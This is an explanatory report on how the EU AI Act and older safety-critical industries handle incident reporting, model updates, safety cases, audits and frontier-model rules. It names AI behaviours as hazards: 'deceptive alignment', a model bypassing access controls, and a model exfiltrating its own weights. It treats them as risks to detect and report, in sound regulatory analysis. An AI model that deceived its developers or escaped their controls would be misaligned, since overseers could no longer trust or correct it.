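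The definition is difficult to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, and that industry has broadly criticised this. For example, engineers can restore gas to a city after a week, so on a literal reading a week without heating in January might not count as "irreversible". The outage would still be reportable if it seriously harmed someone's health, but the deadline would be fifteen days, or ten if someone died. By contrast, the definition does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, so on a literal reading one discriminatory rejection by a hiring tool could qualify.

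Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission instead published a draft, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out. The draft also predates the July amendments, so its timetable is out of date.

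According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Gradual deterioration can therefore lead to a reportable incident even if nothing visibly breaks, but only if one of the listed harms follows. If an operator overrides a wrong command in time to prevent harm, the event is a near miss and Article 73 does not apply.

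Until the final guidance arrives, the gas firm would be wise to send an initial report within two days of any large loss of supply. Sending a report that proves unnecessary wastes a few hours of work, which is better than committing a breach by reporting late.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Under the amended Article 75, providers whose systems the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office instead. This would apply to a company that sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model. The gas firm would still report to a national authority, because critical infrastructure is an exception. The AI Office must pass the information to the member state where the provider or its representative is based. Article 75 does not mention the state where the harm happened, which seems to be an oversight.

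Under Article 73, medical device makers report only breaches of fundamental rights. So do providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### Investigation, correction and recall

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers often respond to a failure by restoring an earlier version or installing a fix, and either could destroy evidence. The gas firm should first copy the model, settings and logs from the affected station, then inform the authority, then make the repair. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

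Under Article 20, the duty to correct a system applies even if no incident has occurred. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform sellers and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority. A near miss could therefore lead to a notification. If detection fell below the level declared in the instructions, the gas firm would have a strong reason to act.

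Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall covers systems that customers already have. Recall can mean returning the product, taking it out of service or disabling it, so a software firm may be able to do this remotely. The gas firm should avoid disabling every station at once. It could first confirm that the mechanical valves are working, then disable the stations one district at a time.

### Whether these duties already apply

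It is unclear whether providers must already report serious incidents. The July amendments postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. But Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which took effect with the rest of the Act on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for the reporting duty, so a provider could conclude that the duty already applies.

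The text does not support that conclusion. Both articles apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, and a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the later dates for Article 6. Applying Article 72 before those dates would also make little sense, because providers would have to monitor compliance with requirements that did not yet apply.

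Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it, exempts systems released before the postponed dates from the entire Act apart from the bans. Every system now on the market predates those dates, so the exemption covers them even if Chapter IX already applies to high-risk systems. Someone could argue that it does, because Article 6 describes which systems are high-risk whatever its own start date, legislators would have postponed Chapter IX if they had wanted to, and reporting a death does not depend on any technical requirement.

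Articles 72 and 73 therefore do not bind anyone yet. They will first apply to providers of Annex III systems released from 2 December 2027, and of AI in Annex I products released from 2 August 2028. The same reasoning applies to the conformity assessment in Article 43, which is in Section 5 and was also left out of the formal postponement. Older duties under other laws still apply. For example, makers of medical devices must report accidents under device law.

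Article 111(2) could also keep a system released in November 2027 outside monitoring and incident reporting for years, because it covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. The AI Act would not require the gas firm or its customers to report an explosion until the exemption ended, which normally happens when the system's design changes significantly. Incident statistics from the Act's first years will therefore omit much of the AI in use.

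### Changes that need a new assessment

An update that passes a developer's automated tests can still be a substantial modification under the AI Act, so the developer has to check. If it is one, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if only one existing customer will use the new version.

A change counts as a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or changes the system's intended purpose. Changing a dashboard's colour would normally do neither. Retraining can easily affect compliance, but it does not count if the provider planned it in the first assessment.

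The Act does not define how detailed such a plan must be. For systems that "continue to learn" after release, Article 43(4) requires the provider to determine in advance the changes to the system and its performance, and to describe them in the technical documentation. It isn't clear whether a model that engineers retrain once a year "continues to learn". The general definition uses the looser phrase "foreseen or planned", which might cover a single sentence announcing future updates. A provider should follow the stricter wording in either case, since a plan without performance limits gives an authority little reason to accept the exemption. American medical-device regulation has a formal version of such a plan, called the predetermined change control plan.

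The word "affected" is also unclear, because it could include improvements. An update may raise average accuracy while making the system worse for a particular group. The provider would have to test for that before concluding that the system still complies.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through several of these problems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. These companies have an interest in a narrow definition, but the paper's cases are still useful.

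In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, and the retailer would then become the provider. CERRE's variants, in which the retailer or the vendor changes only one thing, are much harder to classify.

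The table sorts typical changes. CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so the table's answers are an interpretation of the Act.

| Change | New assessment? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix with no effect on performance or purpose | No | Compliance and purpose stay the same |
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | No, if the provider planned it and the new version passes the planned tests | Without a plan, unclear: results may shift between groups even if average accuracy holds |
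| New alarm threshold or shortlist cut-off | Usually no, within a range that the provider tested and described | Outside that range, probably yes, though no code or training data has changed |
| New base model | Probably yes, unless the first assessment covered this replacement | Unclear whether a general plan to "upgrade the model" is enough |
| New type of data or new function | Probably yes | New risks, and test results that no longer describe the system |
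| Same use for more people or places | Unclear | How narrowly the provider defined the intended purpose |
| New high-risk use | Yes, unless planned | Change of intended purpose |
| Update to another system that supplies input | Unclear | Nobody has changed the receiving system |

Setting a new threshold carries a particular hidden risk for deployers. In one of CERRE's variants, a retailer's human resources department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's interface. The retailer can reasonably argue that the vendor foresaw this use because it offered the setting. That argument is weaker if the vendor tested only part of the available range, so vendors should block the untested values.

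The last row comes from CERRE's hospital example, in which four vendors supply connected systems. One vendor's system estimates the risk of surgery, and another's uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its post-operative alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now perform worse, because their maker tested them with the old risk scores. The first vendor has followed its plan and the second has changed nothing, so probably neither needs a new assessment, even though the combination may be less safe. Monitoring is the better safeguard here, since Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

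Most general-purpose assistants have never had a conformity assessment that could serve as a baseline. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on such an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a first assessment. It is less clear whether the same applies when staff use the company's ordinary assistant to summarise CVs, or to compare candidates before ranking them by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. It also points out that an AI agent might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it, which the rule on changed purposes does not fit well.

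### Retraining after a new pipeline opens

Suppose a new transmission pipeline will feed forty of a gas distributor's stations from a second direction. Pressure at all forty will change faster than before, and at twelve it will also exceed the maximum stated in the instructions. The distributor tells the gas firm sixty days ahead, as the monitoring plan requires.

Opening the pipeline is not a substantial modification, because the definition covers only changes to the AI system. If the firm did not change the model, it would need no new assessment, however poorly the model suited the new conditions. It would still have to correct the system under Article 20 if performance fell below the required level.

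The twelve high-pressure stations are outside the tested range, so the distributor should suspend the software there before the pipeline opens and rely on the mechanical valves. For the other 28, the firm can simulate the faster pressure changes in advance. If the current model meets the original pass marks in the simulation, it can stay in use under daily review. If it doesn't, the distributor should suspend it at those stations too.

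The firm then wants to retrain the model. In its first assessment, it planned to release a new version every autumn, using the same sensors, model design, pressure range and release tests. A version for the 28 stations fits that plan if the faster changes are within the conditions the firm originally described. If it also passes the tests, it needs no new assessment. The firm records the results and updates the file.

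A version that also covers the twelve stations does need a new assessment. The higher pressure changes the conditions of use, which are part of the intended purpose. It also affects compliance, because the original data and tests did not cover such pressures. None of this was planned for in the first assessment.

The firm should therefore make two releases. The planned autumn version can go to the 28 stations at once, while the software stays off at the other 12. For those 12 stations, the firm revises the statement of purpose and the risk file, collects measurements from the new pipeline, sets its pass marks and tests a second version. It then repeats the internal assessment and signs a new declaration. No notified body takes part, so the delay depends mostly on how long it takes to gather enough data. If the distributor itself retrained the model for those stations, it would become the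 provider and have to do this work.

If the firm had first released the system before 2 December 2027, there would be no earlier assessment and no approved list of planned changes. If extending the pressure range counted as a significant design change, the firm would have to bring the whole system, including its monitoring plan, into compliance for the first time.

The firm can use the new assessment to prepare for the next pipeline. It could set a maximum pressure and rate of change, require several weeks of measurements during which the software issues no commands, and list the tests that a new version must pass. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Under internal control, the gas firm both makes and approves that choice, so a plan that permits too much could remain in place until an authority asks to see the file.

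## How older safety-critical industries do it

The AI Act leaves open how much testing is enough and how detailed a plan for updates must be. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and reactors have had working answers to such questions for decades.

Those answers rest on assumptions that are roughly true of a valve or a flight computer. Engineers can write down what the product should do, find the part responsible for each function, look up how often such parts fail, and expect the design to stay the same for years. Most of these assumptions are false for a trained model. It learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has a full specification. Developers may replace it several times a year, few models have a known failure rate, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions.

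### The dispute over the comparison

Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, private firms lead AI development, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes too fast.

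Most of these objections concern weapons treaties and proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is harder for an inspector to tell what someone is training on rented computers than to weigh uranium. This difficulty has little bearing on whether a firm selling gas-control software should keep a list of hazards.

A newer group of works covers domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear reactors and civil aviation. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic". Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds, as nuclear operators do. Judge and colleagues want a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise. Researchers in this group still tend to recommend adapting the older rules, because AI models are opaque and their safety goals can be ambiguous.

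Some of the optimism may come from how Hatz chose the works. The review covers only those that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. A researcher who found nothing useful in the comparison would have little to recommend, and so would tend to be left out. Hatz also argues that the analogy is useful even where the two fields differ, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, but it only supports using the analogy as a source of ideas. It gives no reason to expect any particular borrowed rule to work, so each one needs checking separately.

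### Matching the effort to the harm

Software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces needs more scrutiny than software that runs a cabin reading light. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a set of objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as tests that cover every requirement.

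| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The level describes how carefully a team worked rather than a measured failure rate, because nobody could fly a new aircraft long enough to observe a fault that should occur less than once in a billion hours.

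Carmakers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which depend on how badly a fault could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. Factories and process plants use Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). A risk assessment sets the target level, and engineers then determine how much the safety function must reduce the risk (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

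Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure rates. At SIL 2, a function that rarely has to act fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The hypothetical gas system, which should detect 99.5% of dangerous pressure rises, would miss one in 200, which is within that range. That alone wouldn't qualify it for SIL 2, because the industrial standard also prescribes design and testing methods, most of which are meant for conventional software.

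The AI Act's scale is much cruder. It classes a system as either high-risk or not, so a gas controller and an exam-marking tool fall under the same articles. Some frontier developers have their own tiers, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which Feakins and colleagues see as a potential counterpart to SILs. The likeness is loose, because an integrity level belongs to one function with a known place in a machine, while the developers' tiers depend on what a model can do, and each company writes its own. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards to support the tiers, though they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs too.

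A general-purpose model also has no single worst failure. If its level depended on the most dangerous use anyone could find, developers would have to apply the same rigour to an email assistant as to a flight computer. Setting a level for each use separately would avoid this, but nobody would be responsible for the rigour of the shared model.

The testing methods behind the levels transfer even less well to neural networks. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which makes sense for code with many branches. A neural network's code is mostly repeated arithmetic with few branches, so one input can exercise nearly all of it. The learned behaviour depends on the network's weights, which this kind of coverage doesn't measure.

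The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing alternatives. EASA (2026) wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It distinguishes four levels of AI by the human role:

- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.
- At level 1, it assists a person.
- At level 2, it acts under human oversight.
- At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

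These levels describe who acts, so a firm still needs a separate judgment of how bad a failure would be.

EASA applies the same principle to tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it must be qualified if people rely on its output in safety-related work without that check. Any firm whose engineers use AI to write safety-related code could adopt this rule now.

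The binding aviation rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised machine learning, but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency also wants room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

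### Tracing requirements to tests

Makers of medical devices use "design controls" to connect what users need with what engineers test. For example, a nurse using a drug pump needs to learn quickly that its tube has blocked. The team turns this need into a measurable requirement, perhaps an alarm within ten seconds that is audible at five metres, and then designs the circuit and code. Verification checks that the design meets the requirement. Validation checks that the finished pump meets the original need, for example by trying it with nurses on a noisy ward. A table links each need to its requirement, design and tests, so a reviewer can spot a requirement that nobody tested.

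According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule in force since 2 February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical devices, which brings US requirements closer to those of other regulators. A firm that sells diagnostic AI in several countries can therefore build more of its work on one quality system. The agency also replaced its old inspection technique when the rule took effect, according to the answers to frequent questions in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Healthcare Packaging reports that manufacturers had two years to prepare and that the rule keeps familiar elements such as design controls.

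The nearest practice in machine learning is an evaluation suite with a pass mark for each test, but the chain of requirements behind those tests is weaker. EASA notes that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements into smaller ones. "Find pneumonia on this X-ray" doesn't divide into steps that a programmer could write and check separately. The data therefore has to provide part of the specification, and the team has to trace each condition of use to examples in the training and test sets. If a test fails, there may be no faulty line of code to repair, and retraining to fix one error can introduce others.

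European drug regulators have drafted unusually concrete rules for this kind of testing. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, would add AI to the EU's manufacturing rules. It covers models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. It requires an expert in the manufacturing process to describe the expected inputs, including rare variations, and set acceptance criteria before testing starts.

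The strictest provisions protect the test data. If the firm splits the test data from a larger pool, the model's developers must never have had access to them. The firm logs every access and how many times it has used the data. Reviewers also examine which features led to each decision, because a model might reject vials correctly in the test while relying on a shadow from the factory lamp.

PIC/S would also require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is a sensible minimum, but a firm can check it only if it knows how often its human inspectors miss a cracked vial, and some firms will have to measure that for the first time.

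The draft Annex 22 bars models from critical uses if they keep learning during operation or can give different outputs for identical inputs, a ban that covers large language models. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that it is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI. The text was still a draft on 17 November, judging by Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026).

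In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), a regulator named Cuddy said models could be classified by their impact on the product instead of by whether they are deterministic. That would be closer to aviation's approach, and a good argument for it is that a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. But repeatable output makes a failed test easier to investigate, and if the drafters drop the ban, they will need to say how a firm should test a model whose answers vary.

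### The safety case

Much product regulation gives the maker a list of requirements to meet. A safety case puts more of the burden on the maker, who must argue from evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and their use has since spread to offshore energy, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. In 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that form.

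A fragment for the gas system might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Within the tested range, the station keeps pressure below the pipe's safe limit | The claims below |
| Argument | The software and the mechanical valve can each stop a pressure rise, so the pipe is in danger only if both fail | Station design |
| Claim 1 | The software misses at most one dangerous rise in 200 | Release tests |
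| Claim 2 | The mechanical valve fails at most once in 100 demands | Years of maintenance records for that type of valve |
| Claim 3 | Nothing causes both to fail together | Design review, tests with blocked and frozen pipes |

If all three claims hold, both protections fail on one dangerous rise in 20,000 (200 × 100). With twenty such rises a year across the network, that would happen about once in 1,000 years.

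Suppose claim 3 is slightly wrong, and one valve failure in ten comes from ice in a small pipe through which the software's sensor also reads the pressure. Both protections then fail on about one rise in 960, or once in 48 years. Improving the model would hardly help, because even if the software missed nothing else, both would still fail once in 50 years. The firm should move the sensor. A team that looked only at its model's test scores would probably not have found the problem with the shared pipe.

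The fragment also shows where AI is hard to fit in. The model's figure comes only from its own tests, whereas the valve's comes from thousands of similar valves, and the next version of the model will need a new figure.

British regulators expect the responsible organisation to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues point out that this test is hard to apply if a developer takes even a tiny chance of human extinction seriously, because the severity seems infinite and would outweigh any cost.

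The most important recent example is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 for driverless vehicles, which a UN body adopted on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must write a safety case and test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They also need an audited safety management system, data recorders in the vehicles, and continuous monitoring after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

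The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft set no single numerical measure of performance, and a UN session report from March, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, describes an approach that relies less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This avoids a fixed test that manufacturers could train for, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on how well the assessor can find flaws in the manufacturer's argument.

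Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think most of these proposals leave out much of the conventional safety-case method. The proposals concentrate on testing a finished model, whereas a conventional safety case starts with the design and continues until the product goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they passed tests. They also criticise a published template that cites test results for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why those results would support it.

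Their own example starts from the claim that a system will not have a catastrophic impact. It considers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is better organised than a set of test scores. However, its evidence comes from published research, not from one developer's records, so it shows how such a case could be structured but not that anyone could complete one convincingly.

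The AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that only justify a decision already made. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because a company that wants to launch has an incentive to look for supporting evidence and stop when it finds enough, however good its method. Nuclear operators have the same incentive, but a regulator can refuse them approval.

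### Independent review and delegated approval

Few regulators can check everything themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of aircraft makers certify parts of a design on its behalf. European medical device makers choose and pay the notified body that assesses their products. These arrangements bring in expertise that the state lacks, but they can fail, as shown by the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the scandal over industrial silicone in breast implants. Nuclear regulators delegate less, and the US regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants.

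For frontier AI, the closest counterpart is an outside audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas aviation's levels grade how much harm a failure could do.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. For now, then, audits can't rule out significant deception, which makes them least useful for the companies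 that people trust least.

The authors would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI developers. They also want alternatives to audits paid for by the company being audited. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have an interest in a market for audits. Their case for independence is still persuasive, because aviation and medicine have had the same conflict of interest for decades.

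An aircraft inspector's findings usually stay valid for a long time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Firms could do the same with internal reviews. If reviewers name the model version and settings in a sign-off, nobody can quietly reuse it for the next release.

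It is also hard to find people who are both expert and independent, because much of the knowledge is inside the companies under review. Stein and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, suggest that private auditors audit governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the models where safety is most at stake.

### Reporting without blame

Airlines have too few accidents to learn everything they need from them, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A 2014 EU regulation similarly bars employers from punishing staff for honest mistakes they report, but it doesn't protect gross negligence.

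Pilots trust NASA partly because it has no power to punish them. Serious-incident reports under the AI Act, however, go to authorities that can fine the provider. The Act's reporting duty doesn't cover near misses, so a firm has to ask for those reports itself. An operator at one of the gas firm's customers who cancelled a wrong valve closure a minute late might hide the delay if reporting it could lead to discipline. The contract could protect operators who report such errors.

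Ortega, in a study that Hatz reviews, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. This matters more for AI than for aircraft because pilots usually know when they nearly collide, while someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Developers therefore can't depend on users to notice failures. They need examples of reportable events, such as a model bypassing an access control, and automatic checks to detect them.

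Voluntary reports don't yield failure rates in aviation either, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Investigators use them to find hazards. Frequent updates make this harder for AI. A report about a confusing runway sign stays useful until someone replaces the sign, but a report about a language model may concern a version that the developer withdrew last month. AI incident reports should therefore include the conditions of the event and the missing safeguard, which may well outlast the version.

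### Approving changes in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change to a product. This works better for a hip implant than for software that could improve with each new batch of data. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates along with the original product.

A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to FDA slides. The description of modifications lists what the maker may change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker must carry out the updates exactly as specified, according to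 Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its criteria, needs a new submission.

One real example is Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors have trouble telling apart from more than 200 other diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the original with an updated version. Three of the paper's five authors work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA.

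Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can forcefully breathe out after a full breath in). If those data are missing, the software uses version 1. The update had to meet the original targets of flagging more than 30% of fibrosis patients (sensitivity) and correctly clearing more than 80% of other patients (specificity). The maker also had to show that neither figure had dropped by ten percentage points or more.

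Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and judging from the published totals, version 2 was right about eight of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found just 11.8% of cases, so the new data did not improve detection of early disease.

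As intended, the plan let IMVARIA add new inputs and a new network without another full review, but its criteria look lenient. Ten points is a wide margin for a test that finds 41% of cases, because with enough patients a version nine points worse could pass. The fixed targets limit the total loss over a series of such updates, but the minimum sensitivity is only 30%.

IMVARIA also reused the patients from version 1's main study, which allows a precise comparison but, as the authors say, is not an independent validation. If IMVARIA keeps choosing updates by their results on these 300 people, it will gradually favour versions that happen to perform well on them. The draft drug-manufacturing rule about counting each use of the test data would at least make this reuse visible.

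Most software teams already do something similar when they run a fixed set of tests before each release. But a device maker agrees the limits with a regulator beforehand and can't change them after a disappointing result. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes has no such outside check when the provider assesses itself. A developer of general-purpose models would struggle to write a change plan, since its next model may have abilities nobody anticipated.

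The EU may adopt these plans for medical devices. The Commission proposed them in December 2025, and the legislature was still considering the proposal in late August 2026, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). They welcome the idea (one of them works for the device maker Philips). They write that the cost of reassessment now often leads manufacturers to freeze a model at release, even though its accuracy may then decline as patients and clinical practice change.

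Freyer and colleagues also expect the plans to help less than manufacturers might hope. US experience suggests that how much flexibility they give depends on what the regulator will accept, and a manufacturer can list only the changes it can foresee. The plans therefore exclude software that keeps learning from new cases. They are also a poor fit for an AI agent that looks up medical papers in a database such as PubMed, because its advice can change when someone publishes a new paper, even if the manufacturer hasn't updated it.

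## Rules and internal checks at frontier AI developers

The European Parliamentary Research Service summarises the AI Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to assess, so it falls outside the Act's procedure for high-risk systems.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

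The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, but warned in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Computation is a convenient test because developers can calculate it in advance, but it is a rough guide to danger because better training methods let later models do more with less.

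### The EU code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is short, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

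Signing the code gives a firm no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that signs must first write a safety and security framework. For most risks, this has to define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. Every framework must cover four risks:

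- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company sets the tiers itself. It must justify them and leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as capabilities its testers may have missed. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

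Before release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment and explains in a model report why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For example, if the developer argues that a coding model can't break into a well-defended network without expert help, the report should list the release of a new tool that supplies that expertise. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

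The AI Office receives this report but doesn't approve it. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for release but need not include the full test results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

After release, the developer must keep looking for signs that the risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws and searches of public forums. The developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. It can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

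Developers must update the model report when something materially undermines the case for release, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. This works better than the rule for high-risk systems, under which only a change to the system itself can trigger a new assessment. A near miss or a better testing method can require a new model report even if the model has not changed.

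The incident deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems but add a category for security. They start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Event | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
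| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must include any pattern found in monitoring that is connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

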